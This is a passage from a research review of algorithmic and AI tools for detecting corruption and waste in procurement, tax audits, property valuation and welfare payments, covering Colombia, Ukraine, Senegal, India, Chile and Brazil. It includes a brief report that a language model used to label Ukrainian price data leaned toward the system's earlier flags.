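The same difficulty affects larger datasets. *Preventing rather than punishing* (Gallego, Rivero and Martínez, 2020) proposed an early-warning model to identify troublesome contracts before the damage was done. The paper illustrated the model with more than two million public contracts in Colombia and tried to predict inefficiency as well as corruption. In an earlier version, the outcome was whether a contract led to a corruption investigation. A larger dataset gives a model more patterns to learn from but does not correct for investigators' choices about which contracts to investigate. *VigIA* (Salazar, Pérez and Gallego, 2024) describes a later tool meant to help oversight agencies decide which contracts to examine first.

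Goryunova, Baklanov and Ianovski (2021), in *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning*, tried to detect corruption without using verdicts. They took more than a million small Russian procurement auctions and assumed that every auction with two or more bidders was fair. Their program then used features such as the size of the bid and the firm's history with the buyer to estimate how many single-bidder auctions looked like the fair ones. The estimate was up to 46 percent, so almost half of the auctions with this red flag may have been fair.

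The most suspicious group consisted almost entirely of firms that had bid exactly the maximum price the buyer would accept. These firms evidently expected no competition. This might have been because they had a corrupt arrangement or because they were the only supplier for hundreds of kilometres, and the program could not always distinguish the two cases. The assumption about fair auctions is also unreliable, since a second bid can be a sham.

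### Screening unit prices in Ukraine

Analysts can use prices to examine what a public body bought rather than how it ran the tender. *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (Babarytskyi, Bilova and Babarytskyi, November 2026) tested a four-step method on 16,103 food purchases from Prozorro, Ukraine's electronic procurement system.

The program first groups comparable goods. It converts the prices of packs and bottles into prices per kilogram or litre, then groups items by unit and official product code. It merges groups of fewer than ten items into broader categories and splits large groups by the wording of the descriptions, to separate products such as yoghurt and hard cheese. Half of the final groups had 24 items or fewer.

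Next, it measures how unusual each price is within its group, using a robust z-score:

z = (log of the price − median log price) ÷ spread

The spread is based on the median distance from the median, with a minimum of 0.15. Medians are useful here because one absurd entry affects them much less than it affects an average. In one record, a buyer paid 140 hryvnias for a kilogram of sugar, four times the median of 35. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. If the spread in that group were 0.3, the z-score would be 1.39 divided by 0.3, or about 4.6, which is above the threshold of 4 at which the program flags an item.

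An unusual price may have a good explanation, so the third step ranks the items by how likely a reviewer is to find them worth examining. Boosted trees learn the ranking from past verdicts, using 19 features such as the size of the deviation, the quantity and how much the description differs from others in the group. An early version scored an item at twelve times the normal price below some items with moderate deviations. The researchers then added a rule that a larger deviation can never reduce the score.

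Finally, the program explains each score using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the factors that produced it. It replaces features with ordinary values in many orders and credits each feature with its average effect on the score. For example, a reviewer might see that most of the points came from the distance to the group's median and a few from an unusual description. This explanation is more useful to an auditor than the Brazilian model's list of budget items because it identifies a particular purchase and the prices to compare it with.

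To train and test the ranking, the researchers had Claude, Anthropic's language model, judge a sample of 400 items using written instructions. Claude confirmed 54 items as worth an auditor's attention, and 31 of these were data errors. The table gives some of its verdicts.

| Item | Recorded price (hryvnias) | Typical price (hryvnias) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butter | 470 per gram | 400 per kg | Confirmed: wrong unit |
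| Frozen pangasius fillet | 231,800 per kg | 190 per kg | Confirmed: total entered as unit price |
| Sugar | 140 per kg | 35 per kg | Confirmed: overpriced |
| Pork | 35 per kg | 210 per kg | Confirmed: underpriced |
| Whole-grain pasta | 115 per kg | 45 per kg | Not anomalous: dearer variety |

Such errors are worth finding because they distort spending statistics and can hide overpricing, but typing "gram" instead of "kilogram" is a clerical mistake, not corruption. Even the remaining 23 items include goods that were suspiciously cheap, and the overpriced ones are only red flags.

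The language model's verdicts also depended on the information it was given. In a first round, the researchers showed it whether an earlier version of the system had flagged each item, and it confirmed 52 percent of the 50 items that the system had ranked highest. When they hid the system's decision, it confirmed 42 percent. The rounds differed in other ways, such as the comparison prices shown, so the earlier decision may not account for the whole shift. The shift resembles the automation bias that psychologists find in people. If an office retrained its model on verdicts from reviewers who had seen the scores, the model could learn to repeat its own earlier decisions.

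A human check weakened the main result. Babarytskyi and colleagues measured the ranking by average precision, which reaches 1 when all the confirmed items rank above the rest. With the language model's verdicts as the standard, the learned ranking scored 0.81 and the best simple statistical rule scored 0.51. One of the researchers, who is not a professional auditor, then reviewed 80 items and flagged 12 that the language model had passed. With these corrections, the learned ranking's advantage shrank to 0.09, which could be due to chance. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from learning how the language model labels items.

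The method is also better suited to finding large errors than careful theft. The instructions suggested confirming prices above roughly twice the normal level, so a contract padded by 20 percent to pay for a bribe would probably pass. When the researchers planted moderate errors in the data, such as doubled or halved prices, the learned ranking caught only about a third of them. The software has a queue for auditors and requires a second auditor to approve each verdict, but no professional auditor took part in the tests.

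## Field experiments in tax offices and benefit programmes

Tests on old records don't show how officials would use an algorithm's scores. A few governments have let researchers try algorithms on live cases and compare the results with those of ordinary procedures. Most of these trials took place in tax offices, so they mainly measured tax evasion or the accuracy of tax bills, and corruption among officials was a secondary question at best. The clearest measurements of stolen public money come from Indian welfare programmes that used much simpler technology.

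### Choosing firms to audit in Senegal

Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors used their own judgment to choose which firms to audit. They had rules of thumb, such as avoiding recently audited firms, but no formula. An inspector with this much discretion could leave a friend's firm off the list. In the audit programmes for 2018 to 2020, the tax administration used a risk score to select about half of the planned cases, and inspectors chose the rest.

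Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (*How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, 2022) built the score by combining firms' tax declarations with information from customs, the treasury and trading partners. Four indicators measured discrepancies, such as a firm declaring less in sales than its customs records and government contracts imply. Six others measured anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. The researchers gave larger irregularities more points, and gave discrepancies more weight than anomalies because a low margin may only mean a bad year. They then added up the points over four years.

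The researchers set the weights using their own judgment rather than machine learning, because Senegal had few digitised audit results to train a model on and they wanted a formula that inspectors could understand.

Inspectors picked their cases first. The researchers then added the firms the algorithm scored highest in each tax centre, and a committee removed a few firms from the combined list. The study therefore compares the inspectors' choices with the algorithm's highest-scoring firms. Inspectors preferred larger firms. In 2019, the firms they chose declared an average turnover of 463 million CFA francs, compared with 290 million for those the algorithm selected. Low declared sales raised a firm's score, so the algorithm also selected very small firms that inspectors would never have chosen.

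The director general told inspectors to work through their cases in a set order that mixed the algorithm's choices with the inspectors' own. But the case list labelled the algorithm's choices "New methods", nobody could enforce the order, and inspectors had no extra incentive to finish cases they had not chosen.

According to the revised results in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), audits selected by an algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by tax inspectors, and they detected 47 percent less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

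The size of the loss is uncertain. Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89 percent in an earlier version of the same paper. The 2022 study, which had only partial records, found about the same evasion relative to turnover in both groups. In an interim summary, Brockmeyer described the algorithm's audits as faster and less labour-intensive. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who check research code for the World Bank, reran the analysis and reproduced every table in the main text. This makes a coding error less likely, but doesn't show which data and definitions are best. The direction of the result is more certain than the 47 percent figure, because no version found that the algorithm detected more evasion, and inspectors carried out fewer of its cases in every version.

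Inspectors may have neglected those cases because they disliked being told whom to audit, or because they could see that the cases were unpromising. According to Brockmeyer's summary, the firms' observable characteristics do not explain the gap, so both explanations remain possible. Inspectors also audited many firms outside the plan, which limits the influence any algorithm can have. By the team's count in 2022, inspectors had begun 887 full audits, 419 of them of firms that neither method had put on the list.

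### How the Senegalese trial measured corruption

The amount of evasion an audit detects is a poor measure of corruption, because inspectors report less evasion both when they take bribes and when the firm is honest. The researchers therefore planned to survey the taxpayers. The survey outlined by EDI (2018), a British-funded research programme that supported the trial, would link firms' answers to how they had been selected for audit and might ask about bribes through a list experiment.

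A list experiment estimates the share of firms that have paid a bribe without asking any firm to admit it. Researchers give one group of firms a few harmless statements and ask how many are true, but not which ones. Another group gets the same statements plus one about paying a bribe. If the first group averages 2.0 true statements and the second 2.2, about 20 percent of firms have paid a bribe.

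The team eventually surveyed about 750 firms in the Dakar region, most of them recently audited. A list experiment of this size is imprecise. Dividing the firms by selection method and by which list they were shown would leave fewer than 190 in each group, and with a typical spread of answers, the margin of error on the difference in bribery would be almost 30 percentage points. If the result rests mainly on a list experiment, the trial could have missed a moderate fall in corruption. Because most of the surveyed firms had been audited, the survey also provides little evidence about firms that paid to stay off the audit list.

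Still, there is good reason to expect little change. The algorithm's score reduced only the inspectors' power to choose which firms to audit. They continued to decide how thoroughly to audit each firm and to negotiate the final amount with it. In the office for lawyers, doctors and other professionals, the confirmed bill after a full audit averaged 57 percent of the initial claim. Firms can earn such reductions honestly by producing missing documents, but a corrupt inspector could also grant them in exchange for a bribe.

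### Case assignment in Peru

A trial in Peru's environmental enforcement agency suggests that managers can also use discretion well. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts to receive their list of cases from a manager or from an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the automated lists ended that practice.

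The researchers also gave randomly chosen cases a suggested completion date. This raised timely completion by about 4 points, almost as much as the algorithm lowered it. The trial measured productivity rather than corruption. An algorithm that assigned cases unpredictably might make it harder for a polluter to get a friendly analyst, but it would also have to avoid giving the hardest cases to beginners.

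### Valuing property in Dakar

Another Senegalese experiment had the opposite result. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) studied the country's first digital property-tax census, which covered parts of Dakar mainly between 2021 and 2023. The tax depends on the annual rent a property earns or could earn. Most leases are informal, so officials had always estimated the rent from what occupants told them and from their own judgment.

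The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with over 41,600 properties, into two equal groups. In 47 neighbourhoods officials valued the properties as before. In the other 47 they entered 18 visible features of each building on a tablet, such as the state of the fence and the type of cladding, and a formula calculated the value without showing it to them:

ln(value) = constant + β × ln(built area) + γ × floors + effects of the visible features + effect of the neighbourhood

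The built area is the building's area on a satellite image multiplied by the number of floors. Because the formula uses logarithms, β measures proportional changes. In one calibration it was 0.52, so doubling the built area without adding floors raised the predicted value by about 43 percent. When the researchers fitted the same formula to officials' own estimates, β was only 0.36, so the same doubling raised the value by about 28 percent, which means officials were giving size too little weight.

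To calibrate the formula, the researchers hired licensed real-estate assessors to value 4,916 properties. The assessors' daily fee was ten times the officials', so the government could not afford to send them everywhere. The researchers also tested a version of the formula that used only location, built area and floors, without information from officials. They compared all three methods with the assessors' values for 2,289 properties in the census.

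| | Officials' judgment | Formula with officials' data | Formula without officials' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap from the assessors' value, in millions of CFA francs | about 8.5 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Average spread of tax rates around the median | 143% | 60% | 46% |
| Median tax rate, cheapest fifth of properties (4.4% under the law) | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Median tax rate, most expensive fifth (8.6% under the law) | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

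The formulas reduced the average gap by 45 and 56 percent. They also made tax bills fairer, as owners of similar properties received more similar bills and owners of expensive properties came much closer to paying what the law required. Differences between officials accounted for 34 percent of the variation in the gap under the old method, compared with 9 percent when officials only entered data for the formula.

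Even in that limited role, officials often recorded features incorrectly, especially the cladding, which had six categories that a layperson could easily confuse. The formula without their data therefore did better in the census, although it had fitted the assessors' values slightly less well during calibration. That formula still used floor counts that the assessors had collected on site, so a government that wanted to avoid visits would need satellite images good enough to measure building heights.

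The formulas disadvantaged poorer owners because they overvalued the cheapest fifth of properties by about a quarter, partly because they could not account for details visible only on site. Officials valued these properties more accurately when they had met the owner. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overtaxing cheap homes could leave them to officials and use the formula for the rest. But it would first have to predict which homes were cheap, and it would miss 17 percent of them.

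The study judged accuracy against assessors' valuations rather than actual rents, and the assessors saw the buildings only from outside. Their valuations were also used to calibrate the formula, which might have favoured it in the comparison because it had learned their habits. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison in neighbourhoods that had not been used for calibration and got almost the same result. They also built formulas from values that owners and tenants gave in surveys, which were much cruder but still tended to outperform the officials. The assessors' valuations were a reasonable but imperfect guide to actual rents, with a correlation of 0.74 for fully rented properties.

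### Ignorance or collusion

The evidence suggests that officials undervalued expensive houses out of ignorance rather than because rich owners bribed them. Bribery would also produce low valuations, so the researchers checked for it in several ways.

Researchers showed officials photographs of two properties and asked what each would rent for. Although nobody could gain from a wrong answer, officials valued the expensive house at an average of 31 percent of its market value, not far from the median of 23 percent for such properties in the census. Few officials had any experience of this part of the market. About half were tenants, and they paid rents near the bottom of the city's range.

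The researchers also compared visits where the official met the owner with visits where the owner was absent. A corrupt deal would normally require a meeting, so collusion should have lowered valuations when the two met. For the most expensive properties, valuations were, if anything, slightly higher after a meeting, with a median of 31 percent of market value against 20 percent when the owner was absent. In surveys, only 1 percent of owners said anyone had asked them for a bribe at any stage of the tax process, and 84 percent of officials said that owners had offered "arrangements" to none or almost none of their colleagues.

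The survey answers are the weakest part of this evidence because both sides had reason to keep quiet, but the photographs are hard to dismiss. The losses in Dakar were mostly what Bandiera and colleagues call passive waste, meaning waste that doesn't benefit the officials responsible. The algorithm therefore had little corruption to remove, and the trial cannot show whether it would have reduced corruption had there been more.

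In the photograph exercise, officials valued the same house 31 percent lower when they heard that the owner was retired than when they heard that the owner had a job. Ignorance was therefore not the only problem. Many officials seemed to be correcting a tax they considered unfair, as 42 percent disagreed that a retired owner should have to pay it. Such a favour involves no bribe, but it departs from the law in the same direction as a bribe would. Neither a fact sheet on property values nor experience on the job improved officials' estimates.

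### What taxpayers thought

Taxpayers had no strong objection to the algorithm. The researchers explained both methods to nearly 4,000 property owners. For the region as a whole, 50.3 percent preferred the algorithm, but only 44.5 percent preferred it for their own property. Support was highest among owners of the most expensive homes, who had the most to lose from accurate valuation. They may not have known this, since the strongest predictor of preferring the algorithm was the belief that it would produce the lowest bill. Three quarters of owners thought the algorithm was less open to corruption, but many of them still preferred an official.

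To test whether these opinions might affect payment, the researchers described a hypothetical bill and randomly varied the amount and the method used to set it. Halving the bill raised the share of owners willing to pay by about 10 percentage points. Attributing the bill to an algorithm raised the share by only 1.2 points, which could be chance. After the researchers explained that the formula treated similar properties more alike, the effect rose to 2.9 points, though the evidence for it remained weak.

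Real behaviour was broadly consistent with these answers. The tax administration used the version without officials' data for the actual bills in the algorithm's neighbourhoods, and total payments there were 15 percent higher. Visits to the tax office, complaints and appeals were slightly more common, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the larger bills. This acceptance may not extend to uses such as selecting firms for audit, because a firm cannot easily tell whether its score was fair, whereas a property owner can compare a bill with a neighbour's.

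### Why the two Senegalese results differ

Both trials took place in the same tax administration, and Sarr worked on both, so the contrast between them is unusually informative. The property formula was trained on thousands of professional valuations from a representative sample of neighbourhoods. The audit score had no comparable ground truth, because the records of past audits had selective labels, meaning they showed outcomes only for the taxpayers who had been chosen for audit.

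Bachas and colleagues estimate that a machine-learning model using the existing data would have raised detected evasion only moderately, not enough to close the gap. Random audits like Brazil's could provide better training data, but a full tax audit can take months, whereas a property assessor can value a house from the street.

The people the algorithms replaced also differed greatly in skill. The property officials were temporary workers with four days of training, so they were much easier to outperform than the tax inspectors. The inspectors were specialists who often concentrated on one industry or district and knew things about local firms that no database contained.

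Property valuation is also an easier task for a formula than choosing which firms to audit. Location and size explain most of a building's value, and satellite images show both. Firms that evade tax conceal it, and outside records that might expose them were available for only about 28 percent of Senegalese taxpayers. In the 2022 results, the audit score performed better for firms with such records, which suggests that missing records limited its performance. A wealthier tax administration with full data on payments between firms might therefore get better results from the same kind of score.

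The formula's output also went directly onto a tax bill, whereas a risk score for audits has no effect until an inspector spends days or weeks on the case. The inspectors in Senegal could postpone that work. A finance ministry that wants to predict which kind of result it will get should therefore ask how much work the algorithm leaves for officials.

### Finding bogus firms in India

In an Indian state, researchers used a model to look for bogus firms, which exist only on paper and sell fake receipts to real businesses. The model was accurate and inspectors followed it, but it had little effect on enforcement. A business that sells goods for 1 million rupees at a tax rate of 18 percent owes 180,000 rupees, minus the tax it has paid to suppliers. If it buys fake receipts for purchases of 600,000 rupees, it can claim a credit of 108,000 and pay only 72,000. The bogus supplier never pays the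 108,000, and there may be nobody at its address by the time an inspector visits.

Tax officials traditionally found such firms by checking the available information by hand. They had few resources, so they inspected premises only sporadically, according to ICTD's *Improving state taxation capacity using administrative data*, which describes a plan for a similar tool in Punjab. Machine learning looked like an ideal replacement for these methods.

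Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough*, trained a model on several years of tax returns and used it to direct field inspections. The model identified non-existent firms accurately, both in tests on past data and when inspectors visited the addresses. The researchers also withheld a random group of firms from inspection, which let them measure what the inspections added to the tax department's ordinary work. The inspections did not significantly increase cancellations of fraudulent registrations or tax recovery.

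The paper attributes this result partly to selection bias. A model trained on firms that officials have already caught may mostly find firms they would soon catch anyway. In a hypothetical example, a model flags 100 firms, 80 of which are bogus. Inspectors visit half of the flagged firms, including 40 bogus ones, and cancel all 40. The department's ordinary checks lead to 35 cancellations in the other half, so the inspections add only five. The experiment needed a group without inspections because counting only the 40 cancellations would have made the program look successful.

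The other explanation is that the department had trouble fitting the model into its existing systems. An inspector's finding has no legal effect until the department cancels the registration, and recovering money takes further steps. If the responsible officer does not act on the report, or acts months later, the firm can go on issuing receipts or disappear. To solve this problem, the department would need to give someone the authority and a deadline to act on each finding, rather than improve the algorithm.

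The trial did not test whether any official protected the bogus firms, but it comes closer than most studies to separating a prediction's accuracy from its effects.

### Payment reforms that reduced leakage

Some of the best evidence that technology can reduce theft comes from Indian welfare programmes that used little or no AI. The systems checked fingerprints or tied payments to electronic records, and none used a model to predict which officials were corrupt. Researchers measured leakage, the difference between what the government recorded as paid and what households told independent surveyors they had received.

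Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, studied smartcards in Andhra Pradesh, India, which the government introduced in a random order across subdistricts with about 19 million people. The cards linked bank accounts to fingerprints, which made it harder for officials to collect wages in other people's names. In the areas that received the cards early, households earned 24 percent more from the rural employment scheme, which pays villagers for public works, and workers received their wages faster. Government spending on the scheme did not rise, so the extra money evidently came from a drop of about 41 percent in leakage.

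In Bihar, a reform changed how money for the same employment scheme reached village councils. Councils had previously received advances through several layers of officials and accounted for the spending later. Under the new system, they had to enter workers' names and wages in a database before they received the money. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, found that spending fell by 24 percent, while households reported no less work. The official records contained fewer fake households, and the personal wealth of the scheme's officials fell by about 10 percent. The officials' wealth is an especially useful measure because a fall in spending alone might have meant that poor people were losing work.

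The reform also delayed wages. Nevertheless, when India extended it to the rest of the country, spending fell by 19 percent and stayed lower.

Both reforms changed the payment process, so a council in Bihar could not draw the money without entering the names. An inspector in Senegal, by contrast, could ignore a risk score. This difference probably matters more than how sophisticated the software was.

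### Identity checks that shut people out

Strict identity checks can also stop honest people from receiving benefits. The Indian state of Jharkhand required people collecting subsidised food to prove their identity with a fingerprint linked to Aadhaar, the national identity number. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, reports a randomised trial of the requirement covering 15 million beneficiaries. On average, the requirement did not reduce leakage, and it made collecting food slightly more costly. People who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration account lost about 10 percent of their benefits.

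The checks failed to reduce leakage partly because a shopkeeper can still hand over too little grain to someone who has given a valid fingerprint. The government later used the electronic sales records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and delivered less to shops that should still have had some. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the amount of food beneficiaries received. Some shopkeepers had presumably already sold the missing grain and passed the shortage on to beneficiaries.

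The contrast with Andhra Pradesh comes partly from how strictly each state applied the technology. Andhra Pradesh continued to pay people who had no smartcard, and only about half of payments used the new system after two years. Jharkhand made the fingerprint check a condition of receiving food. Allowing exceptions leaves some room for theft, but refusing them means that poor households lose out whenever a fingerprint check fails. The total amount a government saved does not show how much came from preventing theft and how much from people going without.

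### A trial of language models in Chile

Researchers in Chile are preparing to test language models in public purchasing. J-PAL's *Scaling AI in Public Procurement to Enhance Competition and Performance* describes two assistants on Mercado Público, the country's online procurement platform. One helps public buyers write clearer requests that more firms can answer. The other helps suppliers, especially small ones, understand the requirements, study past prices and prepare bids.

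The researchers will randomly assign the tools to individual auctions across several markets. They will measure the number of bidders, the level and spread of bids, winning margins, the success of small firms, and costs adjusted for quality. Without the quality adjustment, a tool that merely attracted cheap, unreliable suppliers would look like a success.

The listed outcomes do not include corruption. More bidders would mean fewer auctions with a single bid, a common warning sign of corruption, but clearer writing alone might explain the improvement. The assistant for buyers could make it harder to hide a specification designed for one firm, or it could help a corrupt official write a more convincing one. To distinguish these effects, the researchers could compare the awards with records of ownership and family ties, or commission independent audits of a random sample of contracts.

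The design may also underestimate the effect of the tools, because a supplier that learns from the assistant in one auction may bid better in the next, even if that auction is in the comparison group. Such learning would still be good for Chile.

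## Procurement systems in use in Brazil, Ukraine and Albania

Few governments have waited for a trial like Chile's before using software to screen tenders. Brazil and Ukraine have run such systems for years, and Albania has promised one that would go much further. The evidence about them comes mostly from their operators and from journalists. It is good on what the programs do each day and who receives their alerts, but much weaker on whether corruption fell, because nobody recorded what would have happened without the programs.

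### One tender notice in Brazil

Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, which ran the audit lottery, also runs a program called ALICE, short for the Portuguese for "analyser of tenders, contracts and notices". ALICE reads tender notices while there is still time to stop the purchase, whereas the lottery's auditors examined money that towns had already spent. The CGU could not do this by hand. It has about 1,157 people working on audits and faces some 500 new notices a day, according to *ALICE*, an account by Borges, Belga and other CGU staff.

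Each morning, the program ALICE downloads the purchasing notices published the day before on Compras.gov.br, Brazil's federal purchasing site. It also collects notices from the official gazette, two state-owned banks and the oil company Petrobras, and it covers purchases by states and towns that use the federal sites.

ALICE then runs automated tests. Some search the text using regular expressions, which are patterns that match many wordings of the same thing. One pattern might catch any sentence requiring bidders to have an office near the hospital, and another might catch a specification so detailed that only one product could meet it. These patterns can detect that the notice demands a screen of an unusual size, but not whether the nurses need one.

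Other tests check the purchase against 46 government databases, including tax records and registers of firms barred from public contracts. An auditor can then find out that a barred firm is about to win before the hospital awards the contract. Borges and colleagues consider these checks the most robust part of the system, which makes sense because a firm is either on the register or not.

Another test compares the price with a reference range drawn from past government purchases, taking account of quantity, location, unit and description. Like the unit-price method that researchers tried on Ukrainian food purchases, it depends on finding comparable goods. The range can also be too high because of past overpayment. If hospitals have overpaid for monitors for years, an inflated price will look normal.

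The program runs its tests twice a day and emails the results to more than 900 users in 312 public bodies. When it rates an alert as critical, it also opens a task in the CGU's audit system. ALICE only selects the cases, and an auditor then reads the notice and decides whether the suspicion holds. The hospital might show that the specification matches the monitors already on its wards, in which case the auditor would close the file. If the hospital has no good reason for the requirement, it might delete it and publish the notice again.

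If ALICE does not rate an alert as critical, it may be emailed to users without any further action. At the end of 2024, 44.6 percent of users worked for the CGU, and 26.1 percent worked for bodies that the CGU audits. Sending alerts to buyers helps honest officials correct mistakes quickly, but it also shows dishonest ones which clauses trigger alerts.

The CGU also plans to show alerts inside Compras.gov.br while officials are still drafting tenders. The alerts would help honest buyers catch restrictive clauses, but corrupt buyers could reword a clause until the alert disappeared. The CGU could reduce this risk by showing buyers alerts from only the simplest tests and keeping the rest for auditors.

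ALICE also had no test for collusion among bidders when its staff described it in 2025, though they hoped to add one. If three suppliers of monitors had agreed in advance which would win, the hospital's notice would show no sign of it.

### What the CGU reports

The clearest result is speed, since an audit that starts from an alert can take as little as 8 days, while a conventional audit takes 400 on average. This compares a best case with an average, and the audits also differ in scope, because checking one clause in a notice is much quicker than examining a whole programme. The difference still matters because a 400-day audit will usually finish after the money has been spent.

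Borges and colleagues set out to examine how effectively automated analysis identifies irregularities, but most of their results describe activity: the notices processed, the tests run and the number of users. They mention financial benefits without giving an amount. They also do not report the number of preventive audits, the total value of the tenders that auditors examined or the share of alerts that were correct.

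The CGU evidently has some of this information. A committee of procurement specialists reviews the tests, and the CGU switches off those that perform badly. Its staff say that users trust the system more because false alarms have fallen. Publishing the share of each test's alerts that auditors confirmed would take little effort and would be far more informative than the number of notices read.

ALICE's history also suggests that software alone achieves little. The CGU temporarily abandoned the system in 2016 because of technical and organisational problems. To make use of it later, the agency also had to speed up its audit procedures, because same-day alerts are of little use if an office takes a year to respond.

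### Why money in suspended tenders is not corruption prevented

Audit offices that publish financial results often add up the value of the tenders they suspended or cancelled. The total is easy to calculate and usually large, but most of it is money the government will spend anyway. The table follows an invented set of tenders worth 1 billion reais that an audit office suspended after alerts.

| What the buyers did next | Value suspended (million reais) | Later spending (million reais) | Difference (million reais) |
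|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the notice and held the tender again | 600 | 570 | 30 less |
| Declared an emergency and bought directly | 250 | 265 | 15 more |
| Gave up the purchase | 150 | 0 | 150 less |
| Total | 1,000 | 835 | 165 less |

The office could accurately report that it had intervened in tenders worth 1 billion reais, but spending fell by only 165 million. Most of that reduction came from purchases the buyers abandoned, and abandoning a purchase, such as monitors for a hospital, is a real saving only if the public did not need the goods.

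Some of the 165 million would also have been saved without the program, because losing bidders complain, ordinary auditors find problems, and competition often brings the price below the official estimate. If, for example, spending on a comparable set of tenders for which the office had received no alerts came in 110 million below the original value, the alerts would have saved 55 million, or about a twentieth of the announced sum.

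Even the 55 million does not measure corruption, because part of it may come from correcting careless specifications, which is passive waste in the terms used for the Italian purchases. And if a buyer had arranged a bribe, they may have collected it through the emergency purchase instead. The audit office would then count the suspended tender as a success even though the corruption had only moved to another purchase.

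A convincing evaluation would therefore need a comparison group. An audit office usually gets more alerts than it can follow up, so it could create one without ignoring more suspicious tenders than it already does. It could rank the alerts, deal with the worst as usual and choose at random which of the middle-ranked ones to follow up. Researchers would then track both groups to the end, recording the final price, the quality of the goods, the number of bidders, later changes to the contract and any direct purchases that replaced the tender. To say anything about corruption, they would also need auditors to examine a random sample from each group without knowing which tenders had been followed up.

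Brazil's CGU is connecting ALICE to a national procurement portal, which will bring in more states and towns. If the CGU connected these states and towns in a random order, as Andhra Pradesh did with its smartcards, it could compare the places that joined early with those still waiting.

### The ALICE 360 pilot

The federal Court of Accounts (TCU), Brazil's external audit institution, has been testing a more ambitious system. TCU's presentation *ALICE 360 V2* (November 2025) describes a pilot in two of its own departments and six state and municipal courts of accounts. The previous version used regular expressions and fixed rules, while the new one uses language models as agents, each with its own task.

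One agent reads an item's description and decides which features should affect its price, such as a computer's processor, memory and storage. A second looks for similar purchases, scores how alike they are and reports differences in price, with reasons. A third reviews the categories every week and suggests changes, which a person must approve. TCU compares the arrangement to the separation of powers. The agents are probably less independent than this suggests, because those that use similar language models may well make the same mistakes.

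The main result is that auditors in one department completed four investigations in three hours, where they had previously completed one. Each investigation therefore took 2.25 hours less. At a labour cost of $72.33 an hour and 20 investigations a month, the pilot's team arrives at a saving of $3,255 a month for each auditor:

2.25 hours × $72.33 × 20 = about $3,255

This is the value of auditors' time. No supplier returned any money, and the court's wage bill stayed the same unless it employed fewer people. The benefit would be more investigations, since an auditor who spent 60 hours a month on 20 could now complete 80 in the same time. The value of the 60 additional investigations depends on what auditors found in them. The comparison comes from users' informal reports, and the team was still developing a structured way to collect them.

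The presentation also gives a return of 32 to 81 times the investment. Dividing the monthly saving by those multiples implies a cost of about $40 to $100 per auditor. That probably covers little more than language model fees, not the cost of building the system and checking its mistakes.

The presentation opens with a much larger figure, potential savings of 5.36 billion reais a year. The national portal recorded about 477 billion reais of purchases in a year, and the presentation cites unspecified research suggesting that 107 billion of this may be at risk of irregularities. It then assumes that 5 percent of the 107 billion is overpricing. Neither step uses any result from the pilot. The figure is a guess at the total amount of overpricing, and all of it would be saved only if auditors found every overpriced item and buyers cut every price.

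The accuracy figures are equally hard to use. TCU gives the system an overall "success rate" of 70 to 75 percent and argues that a higher rate would not be worth the cost. Elsewhere the same range is the success rate for extracting text from scanned documents. If that is where the number comes from, it doesn't measure how often alerts are correct. The argument about cost is reasonable in general, since perfect information is rarely worth the expense, but the right level of accuracy depends on how much harm a missed theft or a false accusation would do, and the calculation includes neither.

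The court of accounts in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul used the system to find overpricing and then confirmed it in field inspections. This is the most valuable result in the presentation because it shows that the software can lead auditors to real losses, but it is also the least detailed. The presentation does not give the number of cases, the amounts or any evidence of bribery.

Each organisation in the pilot chooses the minimum value of the items it wants analysed. A threshold of 10,000 reais brings more alerts and higher fees than one of 1 million, which suits a small team. A high threshold also gives buyers a reason to split contracts, so an office that sets one should look for contracts valued just below it.

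### Official flags and citizen monitors in Ukraine

Public buyers in Ukraine have had to use the Prozorro system since 2016. It publishes the notice, bids and winner of each tender, so outsiders can follow a tender almost as closely as auditors can. If a school district rejects the three cheapest offers for heating repairs because of minor paperwork faults, an automated risk indicator can flag the pattern to the State Audit Service, which decides whether to start a formal check. Auditors publish their conclusion on Prozorro, and the buyer must correct any violation or challenge the conclusion in court.

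DOZORRO, which Transparency International's Ukrainian branch set up in 2016, gives citizens and campaign groups a similar role. Bidders and members of the public can comment on a tender, and trained monitors examine suspicious cases and complain to the buyer, the auditors or the police. In 2018, the organisation added a machine-learning tool that learned from experts' verdicts on past tenders and passed suspicious new ones to the monitors. The patterns in a learned model are harder for buyers to discover and work around than a fixed indicator.

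The experts' verdicts are the weak point because they record what a specialist found suspicious in the documents. The model may learn the specialists' mistakes and miss a corrupt deal whose paperwork is in order. As with government audits, some random checks would help.

DOZORRO's monitors also have no power to cancel a contract. They depend on a buyer who fears embarrassment or an authority willing to act. As with ALICE's suspended tenders, a count of complaints, or even of corrected tenders, therefore doesn't show how many tenders the buyer would have corrected anyway.

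Neither the official indicators nor DOZORRO seems to have had a controlled evaluation that answers this question. Researchers could compare tenders that narrowly triggered an indicator with those that narrowly missed it, as in the study of Chilean audits. Ukraine's open data would let people outside the government do much of this work. Comparing the years before and after the tools were introduced would not be enough, because Prozorro itself changed how Ukraine buys things, and Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 then disrupted both markets and procurement rules.

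### Albania's virtual minister

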